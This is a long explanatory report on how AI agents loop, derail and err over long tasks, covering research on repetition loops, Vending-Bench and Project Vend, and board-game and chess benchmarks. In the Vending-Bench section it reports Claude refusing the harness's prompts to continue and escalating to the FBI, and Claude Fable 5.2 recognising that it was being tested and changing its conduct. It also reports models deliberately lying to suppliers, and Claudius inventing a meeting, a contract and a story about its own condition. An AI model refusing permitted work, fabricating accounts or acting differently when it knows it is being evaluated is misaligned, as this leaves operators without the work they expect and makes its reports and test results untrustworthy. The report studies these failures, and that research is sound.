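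Statement loops usually began when the model could not solve the problem but kept trying. It wrote more and more sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait" and proposed new attempts. The wording still varied, but the model's internal states were already cycling through the same few patterns. The text then began to repeat exactly, and the model assigned each next token a probability close to 1. Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of these loops to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The models they examined attended mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, which contain only the loop after a few repetitions.

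The internal states change before the text does, so a monitor can raise an alarm early. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those states and used it to detect a sustained shift. It caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, depending on the model, usually about 40 to 50 sentences before the exact repetition began. It also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal answers. That rate is too high for a system that stops the model, but it might be acceptable for one that only prompts the model to try another approach.

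Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with the results of Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's figures are mixed. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, which both teams tested, the combined loop rate falls from 62% for the model with 7 billion weights to 56% for the one with 14 billion and 50% for the one with 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stays near 30% at all sizes. Larger size seems to reduce looping in some families, but how a model was trained can matter more. One model with only 8 billion weights, trained on output from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, looped on 15% of the problems.

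### Why an error message can backfire

When an agent sends a failed command again, the harness has usually just shown it an error message. In the experiment described earlier, Gumaan found that the presence of the command in the context mattered more than the message. The full analysis rests on the "corrective gain" of a failure record, which measures how the record changes the probability of the failed action:

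G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed action and o is the error message. The first term is the log-probability that the model writes the action before trying it, and the second is the log-probability that it writes the action again after the harness has appended the attempt and the error. G is positive if this record makes the failed action less likely, and negative if it makes the action more likely.

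Appending the record does two things, because it puts the wording of the action into the context and also says that the action failed. Gumaan separated them with the neutral acknowledgement mentioned earlier, written o₀ here:

copying = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o₀)) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o₀))

The copying and meaning terms add up to −G, where G is the corrective gain. For the smallest model, copying was 21.69 and meaning was 2.23, so G was −23.92. If the error message had worked as a correction, the meaning term would have been large and negative.

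Gumaan ran the test on short Python programs and in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as ones for looking up contacts or creating calendar events. Gumaan gave every model the same failed actions, made by slightly changing correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument. The corrective gain was negative for all six models in the office and for all three of those also tested on programs. In both settings it was about −1.03 per token of the failed action, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. This effect caused the rise from 0.06 to 0.54 in the probability of repeating a failed call. The wording of the action accounted for 83% of the effect.

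The error message itself had little influence. It made failed tool calls slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool again. It made failed Python programs slightly less likely, but copying outweighed this effect. Copying also made the correct action more likely, because the correct action usually shares most of its wording with the failed one. But the failed action gained much more, so its lead over the correct one grew.

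Better error messages did not help much, as expected if wording is the main cause. A longer message that named the right argument made no measurable difference, and one that quoted the failed call made repetition more likely. Repetition also became more likely after a second and third failure with the same call.

Gumaan then let one model, with half a billion weights, work freely on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and six different harnesses.

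| What the harness does after a failure | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Deletes the attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replaces the call with a short description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the failed text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
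| Replaces the call and blocks the text | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repetition. The drop from 31% to 24% is well within the uncertainty for so few tasks, and in the probability test the instruction had almost no effect. The instruction leaves the failed call in the context, where the model can still copy it. The model did solve more tasks with the instruction, but Gumaan could not identify why.

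A clean retry, in which the harness deletes the failed attempt, was by far the worst option. It restores the exact context that led to the failure, and with greedy decoding the same context produces the same action. At a higher temperature a clean retry would do better, because the model might sample a different action.

Removing the failed action from the context stops the model from repeating it. The harness can replace the call with a description of what went wrong, such as a note that an argument had the wrong format. Stating only that an attempt had failed worked about as well at preventing repetition, although it gives the model less help in finding the right call. Alternatively, the harness can block the model from writing the exact text of a failed call.

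Neither method raised the number of tasks solved. In one run, the model sent the same badly formatted command five times while trying to save a number to a file. With the block in place, it kept the bad command and added pieces of the error message to it, which avoided an exact repeat but brought it no closer to saving the file. About 18% of this model's actions were sentences instead of tool calls, such as an announcement that it had canceled a meeting. A larger model might make better use of the steps it saves by not looping.

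### When the record of an action disappears

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied action loops in larger models. It counts a tool call as looping only if the call repeats an earlier one and returns exactly the same result. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

The main test is CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many small tool calls. In one task, the agent has to count groups of online servers on a grid. Qwen3-8B searched for an unvisited server and found one, but did not mark it as visited, so when it ran the same search again, it got the same server back.

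With its full history in the context, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. When the harness summarized the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, the rate rose to 57.3%, and with a limit of 2,048 tokens it reached 64.7%. Summaries with an explicit list of past actions did little better than ordinary ones, and some did worse. With summaries, Qwen3-8B also failed more often in runs that contained a loop (85%) than in the others (68%). Over six models, the average failure rates were 59.5% and 33.4%. Loops waste steps, but part of the gap may exist because hard tasks can cause both loops and failures.

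To test how the record of an action affects repetition, Chen and colleagues took 300 moments at which Qwen3-8B was about to act and either kept or deleted its latest call and the result. The model made the same call again in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Gumaan's clean retries, in which the model also chose its own actions, likewise showed that removing the record makes repetition much more common. But a record can also encourage copying. In another of Gumaan's tests, models became more likely to make a failed call once it was in their context. The experimenter had chosen those calls, and the models were unlikely to write them on their own, so copying could make them much more likely. Qwen3-8B had chosen its own calls, and after the deletion its context still contained whatever had led it to them.

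Keeping the full record isn't enough to prevent loops either, since Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs where nothing was missing from it. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that refused to run repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The model still proposed repeated calls in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the filter.

They therefore trained the model on its own loops. Whenever it repeated a call and later broke the loop, they paired the repeated call, as the bad example, with the first action that broke the loop, as the good one. They then used direct preference optimization, a standard method, to make the good action more probable relative to the bad one in the same context. A program can find the loops in the logs, even in failed runs, so nobody has to label the pairs.

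Training on 8,000 such pairs cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate in runs with summaries from 57.3% to 6.1%, and its steps per task from 15 to 4.7. Its success rate barely changed, rising from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, while its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%. Both halves of each pair are necessary, since Qwen3-8B still looped in 37.7% of runs when it only imitated the good actions.

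The training seems to work mainly by suppressing repeated calls. At 250 points where the untrained Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained model was no more likely to choose the action that had broken the loop, but it declared the task finished 24% of the time, up from 3.6%. It also became less likely to repeat a call when an earlier repeat had returned something new, which was a good reason to repeat it. A version with additional training on other kinds of tasks looped less in all four further test environments, but its success rate rose in only two and fell in the other two.

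### When wrong information helps

An agent that repeats an action and gets the same result has little new information to help it choose differently. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock found that false information can sometimes stop the repetition. They used a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts that block one another in ways the player has to discover. The player wins by moving one particular part within 20 steps.

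In a simulation, GPT-4o received a written description of the parts' positions. With some probability, the description reported the opposite of what the model's last action had done. The model solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when all the descriptions were correct, and almost three times as often when 40% were false. With still more false descriptions, its success rate fell. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials without false descriptions, were about a quarter less common at the 40% level, and became more common again above that level.

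The false reports probably act much like a higher temperature, except that the randomness comes from the input. They can push the model to try another part, but they contain no true information about the puzzle. Accurate reports are not harmful in themselves, since a simple strategy modeled on human play solved the real Lockbox every time with correct information. Zenkri and Brock treat loops as only a possible explanation because they did not test whether preventing loops alone would raise the success rate. They ran only 30 trials at each noise level, and much stronger models than GPT-4o existed by the time the paper appeared.

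### How often do stronger models loop?

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can inspect their probabilities and internal states, retrain them and run them with little compute. The mechanisms may be weaker in frontier models. A line fitted through the corrective gains of Gumaan's six models reaches zero at between 20 and 79 billion weights, depending on which model is left out. Because this range is so wide, Gumaan declines to predict where the effect ends.

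Stronger models still loop in tests, but less often. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Nearly all of these loops were repeated digits in long calculations. Neither model looped on the 2025 AIME problems.

Action loops were more common. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of CodeGym runs when it had its full history and in 34.3% when it had summaries. With summaries, it failed in 48% of the runs with a loop and 12% of those without, a much wider gap than for Qwen3-8B. The harness summarized after only 1,400 tokens, a tiny fraction of what such a model can handle, so the 34.3% rate is weak evidence about normal use. The 21.3% rate doesn't have this problem, although a single repeated call was enough for a run to count as looping. *SciAgentGym* reports a loop escape rate of only 35.7% after errors,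 but its models range from small open ones to GPT-5, so the figure may not be typical of the strongest.

The same model can also loop far more in one setup than in another. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared two ways of using Gemini 3 Flash to answer questions with tools. When the model chose one call at a time, it made the same call more than once in 30% to 45% of tasks, often right after the call had failed or returned nothing. When it planned all its calls in advance, it repeated calls in 1.9% of tasks on one set of questions and 5.9% on another. Accuracy was similar in most of the paper's settings, so many of the repeated calls probably contributed nothing to the answers.

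## How does one mistake turn into a long derailment?

An action loop is easy to recognize in a log because the same command repeats. In a derailment, the agent keeps trying new things but gets nowhere, because it misunderstood something early on and still acts on that misunderstanding. The error leads it away from its task, and it rarely recovers. The best-documented examples come from a simulated vending machine.

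### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models a job whose steps are all simple but which lasts for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers on the web, orders goods by email and sets prices. A second agent plays the person who fills the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season and the weather.

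The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens and take five to ten hours. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

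| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Net worth understates such failures, because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day and can finish with most of its $500 without running a business. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much people's results vary, although the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played.

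Claude's best run shows that it understood the business. It tracked each product's stock and average daily sales, and it worked out that sales rise on weekends, which the human never noticed. The same model, with the same instructions, also produced the best-known derailment in the test.

### The run that ended with the FBI

Claude's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, went wrong because of a delivery date. Suppliers confirm each order and give an expected date of arrival. Claude assumed that its goods had arrived before they had, and told the second agent to fill the machine. The second agent reported errors because the goods were not in storage. Claude could have waited for the delivery email or checked the storage again later.

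Another mistake made the problem seem urgent. Claude believed the game would end after ten days without sales, but it actually ends after ten days of unpaid fees. Claude searched the web for emergency contacts, and at message 193 it asked an "Executive Team" to intervene. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

This announcement had no effect on the simulation, which kept charging the daily fee. The charge was good evidence that the business was still open, but Claude took it as a sign of theft. At message 311 it complained to "All Departments" about unauthorized fees, and at message 359 it reported a cyber crime to the FBI.

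Whenever the model answers without using a tool, the harness prompts it to continue its mission by using its tools. Claude refused, saying that the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI. At message 411 it wrote an imitation of an entry in a federal crime database, which listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack", so by its own count it still had 95% of its money. It then declared that the laws of physics made it impossible for the business to exist. Later it answered with a description of its own silence, and its last reply, at message 1,076, was blank.

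A filter for repeated tool calls would have caught little of this, because Claude kept finding new people to contact until the refusals began. Many of its steps make some sense given the one before. If a closed business is still losing money to unknown charges, it is reasonable to report them. Claude's mistake was believing, without ever checking, that the business had closed. The false statements were now in its context too, much like the context poisoning in Gemini's Pokémon run. The harness's reminder could not correct them because it contained no information about the delivery or the fee.

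The messages read like panic. Backlund and Petersson call the model "stressed", in quotation marks. Their logs record what the model wrote and did, which is not enough to tell whether it felt anything.

### Other derailments, and the full context window

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries, but then went wrong in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before its goods had come, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 for an order worth $272.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

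In its worst run, o3-mini stopped calling tools correctly and instead wrote sentences announcing that it would move on to the next day. It did this for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. The copying effect described in the previous section probably contributed, since each announcement added another example of the wrong format to the context.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and later began writing a story about itself as a despairing agent. In the story, the agent reread an old email and noticed the date. The model realized that its goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine, had them loaded, and made some sales.

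The models do not seem to have broken down because their context filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's history reached the 30,000-token limit with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history was full after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days, long before its history was full. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

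These results count against the idea that the models failed because their input kept growing. They are weaker evidence against memory problems in general, because they compare averages for nine models rather than individual runs. The harness also drops the oldest messages once the history is full, so a late breakdown could still come from losing a fact in those messages.

A model's estimate of its remaining context can also affect its work. Cognition, a company that builds programming agents, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it wrongly estimated that it was running out of context. According to Fortune (2025), the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition switched on a version with a 1-million-token context window but let the model use only 200,000 tokens, and the problem went away.

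### Do the breakdowns persist?

The successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It lasts a full simulated year, during which suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. But it also has clearer instructions and better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

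The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with two later sets of results. The results for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
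| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Every model in the table except Grok 4.3 multiplied its $500 many times over. The first test had different rules and usually ended sooner, so the dollar amounts aren't comparable, and tool use is a better measure. In the first test, all the main models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and on average every model stopped selling before its run ended. In the new test, Andon Labs finds that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse.

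The strongest models still make mistakes, but a mistake no longer ends the business. Andon Labs notes that "models misremember prices all the time", including models that finish with more than $9,000. Some of them also lie to their suppliers on purpose. Other losses come from poor judgment. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. The model once paid a supplier that turned out to have closed, and it bought soda at $2.40 a can.

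An average balance can't show whether a model lost money through one collapse or a year of bad prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, similarly argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

Claude Fable 5.2's belief that it was being tested shaped its decisions for a whole year, though its business kept running. According to 新智元, the model recognized the test and recalled the paper about it. When a supplier closed, it suspected a setup, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, because the public description of the test mentions both supplier closures and complaints. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It came twelfth, which the test's makers attribute only partly to its caution, since it also bargained weakly and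 had trouble remembering things.

### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard even for an agent that rarely makes a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, the probability that it completes n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore have large effects on long tasks. At 99% accuracy, half of all runs contain an error by step 69. At 99.9%, it takes until step 693. A test of single questions would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though error-free runs became about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this is how short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't.

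The formula treats every error as equally serious, and real runs don't work that way. At 99.9% accuracy, only 5% of runs with 3,000 steps would be free of error, but the best models get through a year of Vending-Bench 2 without collapsing. They must either be more accurate than that or recover from most of their mistakes. If e is the error rate and the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, the probability of getting through n steps becomes

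(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten errors completes 100 steps with no unrepaired errors about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repairs none. Repairing nine in ten errors is as good as making a tenth as many. Claude's mistake about the delivery was small and easy to repair, and it led to a long derailment only because Claude didn't repair it.

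### When a model sees its own mistakes

Errors are often not independent either. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and called this self-conditioning. They studied it with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and in every turn it looks up some of the words and adds their numbers to a running total. Each turn is easy, so a model that fails after many turns has failed to keep carrying out a known plan.

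To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of longer text, the researchers changed how many wrong answers the same model saw in its history at the same turn. It did worse when it saw more of them. A likely reason is that a language model learns to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of errors makes another error more likely.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and a 5% chance afterwards. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore makes bad runs worse without affecting error-free runs, which would help explain the wide gaps between runs of the same model in Vending-Bench.

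Sinha and colleagues found that larger models alone did not solve the problem. Reasoning before answering helped more. It reduced self-conditioning and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. A model that works out the answer again has less need to rely on its earlier replies. But reasoning does not prevent every derailment. o3-mini, a reasoning model, still spent those 1,300 messages announcing actions without taking them.

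A conversation with a user can go wrong in a similar way. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces spread over several messages from a simulated user. When the instruction came in pieces, performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models' best answers got only somewhat worse, but their results became much less reliable. Models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too early and then keep it when later messages contradicted the guess.

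It is debatable whether this is a weakness of the model. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. A method that addresses this gap greatly reduced the drop, which suggests that the models could do the tasks once they understood the request. This is consistent with Laban and Hayashi's main result, because a wrong guess about the user's intention is itself an early error, and a model that revised its guesses more readily would lose less performance from it.

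### Project Vend and the blue blazer

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, under the name Claudius. Anthropic's report, Project Vend, describes an episode that began on March 31, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address.

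The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, and Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes then described a meeting with the security team, which never happened, where it learned that someone had altered it as a joke. It told the employees this story and went back to normal work.

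Anthropic could not say why the episode began or how the model recovered. The setup may have contributed, because it presented Slack messages to Claudius as email, so some of its information about its surroundings was false from the start. In the recovery, one false claim seems to have displaced another, since the meeting Claudius invented gave it a reason to stop claiming to be a person.

Newer models seem less prone to this kind of confusion, though the evidence here is an expert's impression and not a measurement. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, says earlier models often didn't realize they were AIs, while current ones understand their situation fairly well.

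Running a real shop remained difficult for more ordinary reasons. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. They planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. In December, Claude ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* with a starting balance of $1,000 and ruined the kiosk's finances by ordering items including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

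In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Five of them had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $95 and $503. Many human start-ups also fail to find customers, so these losses don't show that the agents derailed.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users discovered that asking whether there was a seahorse emoji could send many chatbots into a loop. There is none, but the models answered yes and produced a fish or a horse. Their output then repeated a cycle of correction, apology and another attempt, sometimes for many lines.

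The programmer Theia Vogel looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3, an open model. Its intermediate layers built up a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", just as they would for an emoji that exists. But the last layer can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, which has no seahorse emoji, so it produced a close match instead. The model could detect the failure only after the wrong emoji appeared in its own text.

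The mistaken belief probably comes from training data, since many people also remember a seahorse emoji. Unlike Claude in the FBI run, which never checked its false belief, these models detect their error at once, but they can't correct it while they still believe the right symbol exists. The loop ends when the model gives up that belief, and it won't start in a model without it.

### Gemini's self-criticism

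In August 2025, users shared conversations in which Google's Gemini failed at a programming task and began to insult itself. In one, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to larger and larger things, up to the universe, and then repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick of Google called this an infinite looping bug. Google said that the problem affected less than 1% of traffic and that it had already released updates to address it.

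The final stage looks like an ordinary repetition loop. It is less clear why the repeated text was self-critical. Programmers often write harshly about their own code when a bug won't go away, so a long record of failed fixes may make such language more probable. This explanation doesn't assume distress or rule it out, but the repetition isn't evidence of distress, since models also get stuck repeating digits in the same way.

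### Two Claudes in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model with no task and almost no instructions. The copies usually began by discussing consciousness and philosophy, then thanked each other more and more warmly. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to do it. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations where the models had a task or role.

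The best available explanation is feedback between the copies. If the model tends slightly toward warm, reflective talk, each copy receives a message that already has that tone and takes it a little further. Neither copy brings in a new subject, and no user or game interrupts them. This would explain why the conversations move steadily in one direction, but not why the model tends toward spiritual subjects. Anthropic did not identify a cause, and it included the finding in its assessment of model welfare without concluding that the model has experiences. The feedback explanation would work equally well whether or not the model felt any of the bliss it wrote about.

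## How well do models play board, card and matrix games?

Nobody can calculate the best decision for each day of a simulated business, so Vending-Bench can only compare what different players earn. Board games allow a stricter test, because a program can compare a model's moves with optimal play, exactly in small games and approximately in chess. With cards or dice, even a perfect player often loses, so it takes many games to tell skill from luck.

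### Nim, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models on three games that a casual player can master. The models played against one opponent that moved at random and another that used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which evaluates a move by simulating many random games from it. The MCTS opponent plays well but makes occasional mistakes. In Nim and tic-tac-toe, the models also faced a perfect player.

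In Nim, players take turns removing stones from one of several piles, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. A player can find the right move by writing the size of each pile in binary. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is losing, so the right move leaves the opponent in that position. A separate rule applies at the very end, when no pile has more than one stone. The games started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, or 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary. The columns contain two, two and four ones, so the first player loses against perfect play. If that player takes four stones from the pile of 7, for example, the second player can make every column even again by taking four from the pile of 5.

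The three strongest models in the study, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played Nim perfectly. Against the perfect player, they won all 50 games in which they moved second, the best possible result. They were nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, where the best possible result against a perfect player is a draw. The table shows results for six of the nine models, which played 100 games against each opponent.

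| Model | Wins against the random player | Draws against the perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89 | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 | 99 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 100 |

GPT-5 nano did almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro against the random player. Against the perfect player, it lost 22 games and forfeited two more because it failed to give a legal move. Beating a random player therefore shows little more than that a model can follow the rules.

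Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid to line up four, has far more possible positions. The three strongest models each won all ten games against the random player and lost all ten against MCTS. They lost to MCTS after about ten moves of their own, whereas a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models fail in the opening. However, the length of a game doesn't show which move lost it. With only ten games per model, a true win rate against MCTS as high as 28% would also fit the data. The study predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

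The models could have memorized tic-tac-toe, so Rada and Lisý disguised it. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the nine numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Another version adds 5 to every number, and a third turns the numbers into jumps across a river. Most models played about as well as they did at ordinary tic-tac-toe, although some of the smaller ones did much worse on at least one version. With 5 added to the numbers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its reasoning summaries, but 99% of its moves were optimal. In the river version, 70% of its moves were optimal.

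Memorized positions therefore can't explain most of the good play, though a model that recognizes the disguised game can still use a strategy it remembers. The disguises also made the models reason for longer. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,600 in the river version.

Rada and Lisý then gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its earlier games, without changing its weights. A simple memory labels every move with the result of the game, so a good move in a lost game counts as bad. Their system, REAPER, instead has the model review each game afterward and judge whether each move was sound when it was played. After every 20 practice games, REAPER condenses these reviews into a short list of general rules.

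After 100 practice games, GPT-5 nano drew 86.8% of its games against the perfect player with REAPER and 81.8% with the simple memory. With the reviews alone it drew 82.6%, so most of the gain came from adding the rules. Rada and Lisý tested the memory only on tic-tac-toe, where the same positions keep coming up. In Connect Four, an agent would rarely see a position twice after the first few moves, so it would have to rely mostly on the rules.

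### Illegal and weak moves in chess

The best models of autumn 2026 play chess about as well as a strong club player. The newest ratings come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, published by the independent project ChessBenchLLM. The models play one another and several programs with fixed ratings, and their own ratings approximate those for slow games on the chess website Lichess. Two of the programs, Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, imitate human players of particular strengths.

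| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | fixed | | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high effort) | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 | 98.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
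| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high effort) | 1010 | 657–1364 | 17 | 96.2% |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | | 100% |

A difference in ratings corresponds to an expected score. If R is a player's rating and S the opponent's, the player should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. GPT-6 Astra should therefore score about 74% against Maia-1900. Its whole interval lies above Maia-1900's rating, as does Gemini 4 Carbon's. Claude Fable 5.2 is probably better than Maia-1100, but it has played too few games for a firm comparison with Maia-1900. ChessBenchLLM expects that models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting an opponent's habitual mistakes.

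The same model can play at very different levels depending on how much it reasons. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium effort. Newer models aren't always better. GPT-5.5 at high effort is rated 378, below the random player and far below the older GPT-5.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, now three years old, writes no reasoning and plays about as well as Maia-1100. Earlier research attributed GPT-3.5's chess ability to memorized patterns.

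The last column of the table shows how reliably each player avoids illegal moves. An illegal move, such as moving a piece through another, usually means the model has lost track of the board, whereas it may leave its queen undefended even when it knows where every piece is. Even rare illegal moves add up over a game. If 98.2% of a model's first attempts are legal and its errors are independent, about half of its 40-move games will contain at least one illegal attempt. At 99.8%, only 8% will. ChessBenchLLM allows one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game.

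Such failures decided many more games with earlier models. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, but they lost if they repeatedly failed to give a valid command. Models without reasoning lost 72% of their games this way and only 3% by checkmate, and they won fewer than 1%. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, had no trouble with the commands but hardly ever checkmated its opponent. It drew 90% of its games, most of which ran close to the limit of 100 moves per side.

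Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort. Kolasani and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate a player's chance of winning before and after each move, and counted a drop of at least 30 percentage points as a blunder. GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31% of its moves, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, on 4%.

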